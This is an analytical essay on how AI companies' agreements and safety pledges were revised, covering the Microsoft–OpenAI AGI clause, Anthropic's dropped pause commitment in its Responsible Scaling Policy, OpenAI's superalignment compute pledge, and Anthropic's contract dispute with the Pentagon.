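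Both companies gained from the final terms, which OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October. OpenAI completed its restructuring, was no longer bound by Microsoft's right of first refusal, and could develop some products with other companies. It also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

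Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI was declared, its models would have to stay below a compute limit, but the companies set that limit far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

The table shows how the main terms changed.

| Subject | After January 2025 | After October 2025 | After April 2026 |
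|---|---|---|---|
| New cloud capacity | Microsoft can match rival offers | OpenAI can buy from anyone | OpenAI can buy from anyone |
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | No longer matters for the licence or revenue share |
| Microsoft's licence to models | Through 2030, for technology short of AGI | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
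| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Through 2030, unless AGI comes first | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| OpenAI's API | On Azure only | On Azure only until AGI | On any cloud |

The AGI clause lost its main protective effect in October 2025, although many commentators date its end to April 2026. From October, Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's models whether or not they counted as AGI. A declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, along with two purely commercial terms, Microsoft's exclusivity and the revenue share.

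Microsoft was in a position to hold up OpenAI, which had a costly alternative and an urgent deadline, and the contract did not put a price on Microsoft's consent. But OpenAI had known about the veto since 2019, and it was the one asking for a change. If Microsoft had refused, it would have been using the contract as written. The renegotiation was not forced either, since OpenAI preferred the new terms to staying as it was.

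### The Amazon deal and the end of the clause

Microsoft could bargain over its consent to the restructuring only once. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud division, AWS. On 27 February 2026, Amazon announced a plan to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. AWS would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, and OpenAI would use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips.

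The October terms did not clearly settle whether this was allowed. They reserved API products for Azure but let OpenAI offer other products on any cloud. An agent platform has features of both, since it is a product in its own right but works by repeatedly calling the underlying models.

In a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) the same day, the companies said that the Amazon deal changed nothing between them. Azure remained the exclusive host for "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without keeping a record of earlier ones, and would continue to host Frontier. They described collaborations like the one with Amazon as "always contemplated under our agreements". The definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were also unchanged.

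Those assurances lasted exactly two months. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI's plans with AWS might breach the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella personally negotiated new terms. Foley's (2026) *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* says Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

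Under the amendment OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, it can sell all its products through any cloud, although they will normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. GeekWire cites a report that the cap is $38 billion. At a 20 per cent share, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue.

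In return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft no longer has to give OpenAI 20 per cent of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, and a declaration of AGI can no longer end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft early. The announcement does not mention research IP, so the expert panel may still decide when Microsoft loses access to confidential research methods, at least until 2030.

### A customer too large to sue

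Microsoft's accounts help explain why it might prefer a new deal to a lawsuit. In late 2025 it had $625 billion of cloud orders still to deliver, and 45 per cent of that, or about $281 billion, came from OpenAI. In the year to June 2026 it recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share, and at the end of the year OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion, equal to about three months of that revenue. The figures for that year come from a Microsoft disclosure quoted in Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the AI industry's finances. In May Nadella had put Microsoft's total revenue from the relationship at only about $9.5 billion, which must have covered an earlier period or a narrower category.

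The $24.1 billion was about 7 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion, but perhaps 70 per cent of its AI revenue. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* attributes the latter estimate to Bloomberg. Bloomberg assumed that Microsoft's AI business had kept growing at the 123 per cent rate reported in March and so reached about $34 billion. Microsoft has not published the figure.

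Much of this revenue is what OpenAI pays to train and run its models, so it depends on OpenAI's ability to raise money as well as on demand for its products. If OpenAI left, Microsoft could rent many of the machines to others, including Anthropic, as long as compute remained scarce. Microsoft's quasi-rent is therefore much smaller than its revenue from OpenAI, but it would be difficult to replace a $281 billion customer quickly, even in a good market.

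OpenAI depends on Microsoft too. Its payments of $24.1 billion to Microsoft were larger than its 2025 revenue, although the two figures cover different twelve-month periods. It could not move that much computing work elsewhere in a few weeks. Microsoft's stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI also reduces the conflict between them, because each dollar Microsoft extracts from OpenAI lowers the value of that stake by roughly 27 cents.

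### Opportunism, mutual gain or repair

Microsoft's bargaining position was strongest in November 2023, when it could hire OpenAI's staff, and again in the autumn of 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's signature by a deadline. After the restructuring, Microsoft had no comparable veto to bargain with, and OpenAI had other suppliers. By early 2026, OpenAI could sign with Amazon before settling the consequences with Microsoft.

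The April amendment comes closer to hold-up than the earlier changes, with OpenAI as the party that might have held up Microsoft. Microsoft had planned capacity around OpenAI's orders, the contract was unclear about agent platforms, and a breakdown would have been expensive. OpenAI plainly wanted to sell through other clouds, but again, nothing public shows that it threatened to withhold orders or payments unless Microsoft agreed. Microsoft had also said in February that it had always expected deals like Amazon's, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI surprised it.

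Mutual gain explains more of the record. In 2019 OpenAI was a small laboratory that needed one patient supplier, and exclusivity gave Microsoft a reason to build for it. By 2026 OpenAI was too large for one supplier, and Microsoft wanted to offer its customers models from several labs. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought that both companies benefited from depending less on each other and that Microsoft could now "pick the best of the best models". His colleague Wes Miller added that the change might ease regulators' concern about lock-in. Mutual gain and unequal leverage may both have shaped the deal, since a company can gain from an agreement and still get less than it would have with more leverage.

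A third explanation is that the companies were repairing a definition that nobody could use. They had good reason to distrust it. The Decoder noted that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before signing a contract that depended on it. An expert panel was a sensible way to keep one interested party from deciding alone. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies announced no members or criteria for the panel, and six months later they removed most of what its verdict could affect.

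Fixing the clause would have meant keeping its consequence but improving its trigger. The companies could, for instance, have ended Microsoft's automatic access to any model that passed a given set of capability tests. Instead they chose fixed dates, which are much easier for a court to enforce but have nothing to do with what a model can do. The difficulty of defining AGI explains why the companies wanted to change the clause, but not why they dropped the protection.

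### Did the clause protect anyone?

Even as written, the clause was a weak safety measure. It would have excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from building AGI or required any test before release. Excluding Microsoft improves safety only if OpenAI's board would handle the system more carefully than Microsoft would. Microsoft would also have kept its licence to everything OpenAI had built before AGI, which would have given it a good start on building AGI itself.

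OpenAI's board decided whether to declare AGI, and it had reasons to do so at the wrong time. The revenue share gave OpenAI a motive to declare AGI early, while the $100 billion test and the risk of losing Microsoft's compute gave it reasons to wait. The board never declared AGI, so no one knows whether the clause would have survived a legal challenge.

OpenAI's right to cut Microsoft off may have had some value as a deterrent, because a board that distrusted Microsoft could threaten to use it and Microsoft had to take that possibility seriously. OpenAI had created the right on humanity's behalf, but in 2025 it seems mainly to have strengthened the company's position in talks about shares and cloud contracts for its own restructuring.

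The contract required only Microsoft's and OpenAI's consent, and both gained from the change, as in the earlier example of a testing clause whose beneficiaries are absent. OpenAI's non-profit could have refused on the public's behalf, but it held shares in the restructured company, so it also stood to gain from a deal that made the company more valuable. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained undertakings from OpenAI in 2025, had some power to intervene. Employees could have protested or resigned, but in 2023 they had used the threat of resignation to bring Altman back.

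Musk tried harder than any other outsider to challenge the agreement. In one complaint, reproduced by HackerNoon, he alleged that OpenAI had already reached AGI with GPT-4, which would have put the model outside Microsoft's licence. He cited Microsoft scientists who had described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Musk had no rights under the contract, so at trial his case rested on his donations to the non-profit and on the law of charitable trusts. He also owned a competing AI lab, so Microsoft and OpenAI could easily question his motives.

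## Safety pledges that a lab can revise alone

A lab can revise its own public safety pledge without anyone else's consent, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI each needed the other's signature to change their agreement. Anthropic needed no outside approval to drop its pause commitment in February 2026. Nor did OpenAI when, by several accounts, it gave its alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, far less compute than it had publicly promised. Researchers still rely on such pledges when choosing employers, as do customers when choosing suppliers and lawmakers when deciding how much to leave to the industry.

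### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with safeguards to match what a model could do. If its models became more capable faster than it could build the safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling", meaning the training of more powerful models, "and/or delay the deployment of new models". The wording appears in Mowshowitz's critique, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

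The commitment always had an exception, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have had to admit the danger and press the US government to act.

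Anthropic also adjusted smaller requirements. According to the version history on its website (Anthropic 2026), the company finished one round of tests three days late in 2024, reported the lapse itself, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into use eight days later.

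By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to a more demanding threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed both this requirement and the general pause commitment.

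Anthropic can amend its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) without outside agreement or advance notice to the public. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

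### What version 3.0 kept and dropped

Anthropic split its old commitments into recommendations for the whole industry and plans that it would follow whatever its rivals did. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Anthropic pauses training or release | No general promise to pause |
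| Help with chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of model weights by states | Anthropic must have stronger security at a higher capability level | Recommendation for the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic must make a positive case that risks are acceptable | Recommendation for the industry, plus company plans for security research, monitoring and reports |
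| Assessment of overall risk | Mostly documents on individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in a few situations that depend on its rivals' conduct. Otherwise it decides case by case. In version 3.1 of its policy, it clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which any company could do without a policy.

The Risk Reports cover every public model and some that Anthropic uses only internally. In each report, Anthropic must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks, and in some circumstances an outside reviewer must examine the report. If Anthropic's argument rests heavily on the claim that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. The trust therefore has more power over such a report than over the policy that requires it, because the board only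 has to consult the trust before changing the policy.

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways round Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic added another goal that month, a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

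The red-teaming goal suggests that a public deadline can prompt useful work without the threat of a pause. But Anthropic never had to hold back a model to meet the goal, so meeting it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a goal conflicted with a profitable release.

### The argument that a lone pause would not help

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If a careful lab stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. The careful lab also loses the advanced models it needs for safety research, and probably some of its influence over governments. The world could then be more dangerous than if the lab had carried on.

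Other supporters accepted the change with regret, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, welcomed it. He had pushed for it for about a year and thought unilateral pause commitments had never been a good idea. He thought that protecting model weights from the best-funded state attackers, for instance, might require a pause of several years. He also expected a long period in which a lab could not prove its models either safe or dangerous. A lab that paused then would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

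Karnofsky's other main argument is that the old policy discouraged honest assessments of models. A finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, and he felt what he called enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

To see why the pressure arises, suppose a lab would lose 100 by declaring a dangerous ability, because it would then have to pause. If it kept quiet, it would lose 40, but only if outsiders later showed that it had missed the ability. A lab that counts only its own losses would never declare the ability, since it would lose more by pausing than by being exposed. If declaring meant losing only 10, through extra safeguards and an unflattering report, the lab would do so once it put the chance of exposure above 25 per cent.

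The public learns more under the lighter rule, but that information does less to protect it. The example also depends on the lab judging its own models. An outside judge with nothing to lose from a pause would not have the same temptation, so Karnofsky's argument supports changing who decides at least as much as dropping the consequence.

Danger may also rise slowly during the long period of uncertainty, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, worried about this "frog-boiling" effect. A fixed threshold is crude, but it at least forces a decision on a particular day.

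### A mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but viewed it more favourably after studying it. They thought Anthropic's best option was to drop the commitment, explain why, and offer something else. If it had kept the commitment, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little to the danger.

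They also noticed that before the change, Anthropic started with a high standard and could lower it if rivals were careless. It now starts with a lower standard and raises it if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. A pause would have been a costly signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, whereas a report admitting high risk, published alongside a release, would attract much less attention.

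Williams and Freund's approval depended on how Anthropic used its new freedom and how other companies responded. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, and some might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Williams and Freund also thought that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it released its most capable models. Neither promise would have required Anthropic to stop while others continued, so the argument about rivals does not explain why it left them out.

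### People who took the pledge seriously

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly rather than break the commitment quietly later. But he objects that the company had benefited from people believing its promise, and that a good reason for breaking a promise doesn't remove the obligation to those who relied on it.

He has a fair amount of evidence. In an online exchange about the original policy, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused the sceptic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a critic who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. His account rests on his memory of private conversations, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, largely concedes the point. Thomas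 wrote that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement.

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued more specifically that Anthropic and its staff had used the apparent firmness of the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agreed that the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment, but thought an earlier impression that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art had mattered more. He disagreed about regulation, saying Anthropic had hoped to show that such rules worked in practice so that legislators would adopt them.

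A safety promise meant for difficult moments gives little assurance if it lasts only while conditions are favourable. Defenders of the change can reply that every version of the policy was open to amendment and that careful readers knew it. Habryka himself thought the old policy unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it. But Anthropic had more control than its readers over the impression the policy gave. It could have stated its power to amend the policy beside the pause commitment and described the commitment as a current intention.

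### A delay without a promise

Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic nevertheless postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. The delay could grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

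This is good evidence for Karnofsky's view that a lab can slow down without having promised to. It also counts against Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's October share-sale filing, which was that the company would slow down only together with the industry. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, but six weeks may or may not be long enough to count.

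Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the decision, although concurrent rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may have affected the price. If investors do welcome a short delay, one reason to fear a pause commitment is weaker than it seemed.

Still, the delay gives outsiders less than the 2023 pledge appeared to. Anthropic chose its timing and length, and will judge for itself whether the work is good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. Outsiders cannot tell in advance what would lead the company to that conclusion.

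### OpenAI's 20 per cent of compute

OpenAI's promise appeared easier to measure. On 5 July 2023, the company announced a "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. It pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. The same announcement invited researchers to apply for jobs on the team.

Less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20 per cent. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team never used close to the promised amount. The sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but their account fits what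 Leike said publicly.

One of Fortune's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the figure. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and so owed the team 20. It could have delivered 5 units a year for four years, or 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. Under the second schedule, a team that had received almost nothing after ten months could not have proved a breach. The pledge also covered only compute secured by the date of the announcement, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the 20 units would be only 2 per cent of it.

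OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. When Leike left, Altman publicly agreed with him that the company had "a lot more to do". That August, after US senators had asked about the pledge, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This wording covers far more than the original team's research. It could include filtering harmful answers from a commercial product, much of which OpenAI would have had to do anyway. OpenAI presented this as its 2023 pledge rather than a revision, and published no accounts that would let anyone check whether it had met either version.

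### Does either case amount to hold-up?

Anthropic might itself have been the victim of hold-up if a supplier, investor or customer it depended on had demanded weaker commitments. There is no public evidence of such a demand. Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Defense Department when it published version 3.0, but the change was under way long before that dispute became public. Thomas dates the first internal discussion of something like the new policy to January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it the following month.

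Staff are the more plausible victims. The table applies the four-part test to them.

| Condition | Anthropic's staff | OpenAI's Superalignment team |
|---|---|---|
| Specific investment | Moderate: some chose the job partly for the pledge, but most of their skills are useful elsewhere | Moderate: researchers planned work that needed a great deal of compute |
| Gap in the agreement | Yes: the board could amend the policy | Yes: no schedule and no agreed way to measure 20 per cent |
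| New demand | No | No explicit demand, though staff had to work with less compute |
| Costly exit | Varies with unvested shares and other offers | Low for the leaders, higher for some others |

Suppose a researcher turns down $600,000 a year elsewhere to take $500,000 at a lab, because she values working under its pause commitment at $150,000 a year. The lab then drops the commitment. If the other job is still open, she can leave, or the lab can keep her by paying $100,000 more. But if she has spent two years learning the lab's own testing system and her best outside offer is now $450,000, she stays, earning $100,000 a year less than the job she refused would have paid.

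The lab has gained from her investment, as a party does in hold-up, even though it has asked her for nothing. How close the case is to hold-up depends on the lab's intent and timing. It is very close if the lab dropped the pledge because it knew she was unlikely to leave, but if the lab would have dropped the pledge whatever her position, she has suffered a loss from its change of plan.

It is hard to say how many people resemble her. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for "some responsible or positive practice", and he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may name such a practice to look like a good fit. Anthropic has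 also grown to more than 5,000 people. A researcher with experience there usually has other offers, and Leike left OpenAI and joined Anthropic in the same month.

Staff who leave a lab can lose more than the difference in salary. In exit papers from early 2024, OpenAI threatened to take away departing staff's vested shares unless they promised not to criticise the company, as Vox reported that May. Altman said OpenAI had never carried out the threat, and the company dropped the terms. Anthropic's policy rules out agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, which reduces one deterrent to leaving.

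Competition explains much of Anthropic's decision. The company blamed a "collective action problem", but conceded that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claimed in its share-sale filing that it would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI.

But the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a careless rival was about to cross a threshold. Version 3.0 mainly added the freedom to cross one first. This suggests that the burden of a pause mattered apart from competition, though competition may also have played a part, since a leader may fear losing its lead during a pause.

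The pattern of Anthropic's changes supports time inconsistency as an explanation. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had already built, and dropped the stronger security it had yet to pay for. It narrowed one requirement eight days before applying it, and removed a second requirement two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out a breach of the threshold. Karnofsky says the company had learned which commitments were achievable. This is probably true as well, since more than two years of testing had shown how rarely evaluations give a clear answer. Learning and rising costs tend to coincide, because a company studies a requirement most closely when it will soon have to meet it.

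OpenAI's case looks like time inconsistency combined with moral hazard. Chips were scarce, commercial products needed them, and research on future systems could always be postponed. Sutskever had also lost his board seat in November 2023, so the team had a weaker sponsor when it asked for compute. Outsiders could not see how OpenAI divided its compute, and learned of the shortfall only because people left and spoke about it. Anthropic published its change on the day it took effect, which made the change much easier to criticise but also much harder to call deceptive.

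A pledge that a lab can freely revise also gives it less protection against hold-up. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. If a cloud provider asked for looser safeguards, Anthropic could answer that its policy forbade them, but a provider that knows the board can amend the policy within weeks has less reason to accept that answer. A pledge that the lab could not easily change would strengthen its bargaining position as well as restrain it.

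### What people who relied on a pledge can claim

Staff have a legal claim only in unusual circumstances. Both labs are based in California, where two state Supreme Court decisions outline when such claims can succeed. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), a man moved his family from New York to Los Angeles after a company made promises about job security and pay that he alleged it never intended to keep. The court let him sue for fraud. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had told its managers that it would reassign them if it abolished their jobs, as long as its business plans did not materially change. The court let the company end this policy because it had lasted a reasonable time, the company had given reasonable notice, and nobody lost benefits they had already earned.

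Anthropic's pause commitment is closer to *Asmus*. The company reserved the right to amend the policy and followed it for more than two years, and no evidence has emerged that the original promise was insincere. A researcher might have a better case if a manager had personally assured her that the pause would never change, though she would still need to show what she had lost. The OpenAI team could point to a more definite figure, but there was no clear date by which OpenAI had to meet it.

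Staff can fairly expect more than the law gives them. By Thomas's account, Anthropic's employees had access to drafts for at least three months before version 3.0, which gave some of them time to object or look for other work. Candidates considering an offer in those months had no such warning unless someone told them. A lab that uses a pledge to recruit people should at least tell candidates when it is thinking of dropping the pledge. But having relied on a pledge doesn't entitle staff to keep a bad policy in force, because other people bear the consequences too.

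Customers have less to complain about. Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place, so the change did not immediately make the product they had bought less safe, and many could leave with little or no notice. A business that needs a particular safeguard to continue can ask for an enforceable commitment in its contract.

Lawmakers lost time if they held back because voluntary commitments seemed to be working. Nobody owes them compensation, but only they can replace the pledge with a legal duty, and they have partly done so. Williams and Freund note that the labs' frameworks served as a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation that would solve it. Amodei's November essay moves in that direction by proposing compulsory risk assessments, independent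 testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

A law can bind a lab to its safety pledges and still let the lab revise them alone. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow a safety framework, but the developer writes that framework and may change it. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone that the justification is good.

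## When the other party is a government

A government that dislikes a lab's terms can take its business elsewhere, but it can also regulate the lab, change the law that governs their contract, or tell other companies to avoid the lab.

Contractors have some legal protection. When the US government cancels a contract for its own convenience, the contractor usually recovers its costs and a profit on finished work, but not the profit it expected on the rest. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing competitors, and Congress later abolished those rules. The Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its promise. But the government usually owes nothing when a general law, passed for public reasons, incidentally interferes with one of its contracts.

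### The obsolescing bargain

*Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), by the economist Raymond Vernon, describes how a government's leverage can grow after a company invests. A mining company that has not yet invested can choose between several countries, so a government that wants the mine offers generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine and built a railway to it, neither can be moved to another country. Vernon called the original deal an "obsolescing bargain".

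Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and then earns 180 after running costs. A tax of 30 per cent leaves the company 126, so it builds the mine. If the government raises the tax to 80 per cent once the mine is built, the company keeps 36, which is still better than abandoning the mine. In Chile, American companies developed the largest copper mines. The government raised their taxes, then bought majority stakes, and nationalised the mines in 1971.

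Vernon's theory fits data centres well. A company can choose between Texas, Norway and Abu Dhabi, and may get a tax break for its choice, but it can't move the buildings or the power lines afterwards.

The theory fits AI models less well. In 1987 the business scholar Stephen Kobrin found little sign that foreign manufacturers lost leverage over time in industries where technology kept changing, because host governments still needed them for the next product. Unlike a seized copper mine, a lab's current model might be outdated within a year of a government seizing it.

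American labs are also dealing with their own government, unlike the companies Vernon described. A foreign investor can often take a dispute to international arbitration under a treaty, but an American lab with a complaint against the federal government has to rely on American courts.

### Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin described the relationship, mostly from undisputed evidence, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic built the Claude Gov models for national security work and obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Defense Department (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement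 worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

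In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans.

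A Pentagon spokesman said in February 2026 that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to a Fox News report carried by radio station WFMD. The dispute was therefore largely about who would decide which uses to allow. In Grossman and Hart's terms, an "all lawful uses" clause gives the buyer the residual control rights, because it lets the buyer choose any use the law does not forbid. The government can also change what is lawful. Congress can amend the surveillance statutes, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons without asking Congress or the supplier.

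Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. At a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders offered to consider exceptions to the two limits, but Under Secretary Emil Michael took this to mean that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic for permission in real time. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes media reports in the court record that identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to how it had used Claude.

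### The threats and the designation

On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

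Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement.

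Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

The government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal basis for his ban on all commercial activity. The Justice Department also said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had switched to a competing model for a contract with another agency.

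Hours after the Pentagon announced the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work, which allowed their use for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the terms it published relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. Within days, after criticism, it added more explicit language on surveillance. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a competitor's deal, dismissed OpenAI's technical safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

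Press reports said that xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard. In April The Information reported that Google had also agreed to "any lawful government purpose", in a contract that discouraged the two disputed uses but gave Google no veto over them. The Pentagon therefore had several alternatives to Claude.

### Two rulings on two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the designation under the older statute, along with the orders of 27 February. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the newer one while it heard the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department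 of War*.

The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, enacted after Congress grew concerned in 2010 about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Covert sabotage or subversion | Manipulating a product to deny a function, whatever the motive |
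| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
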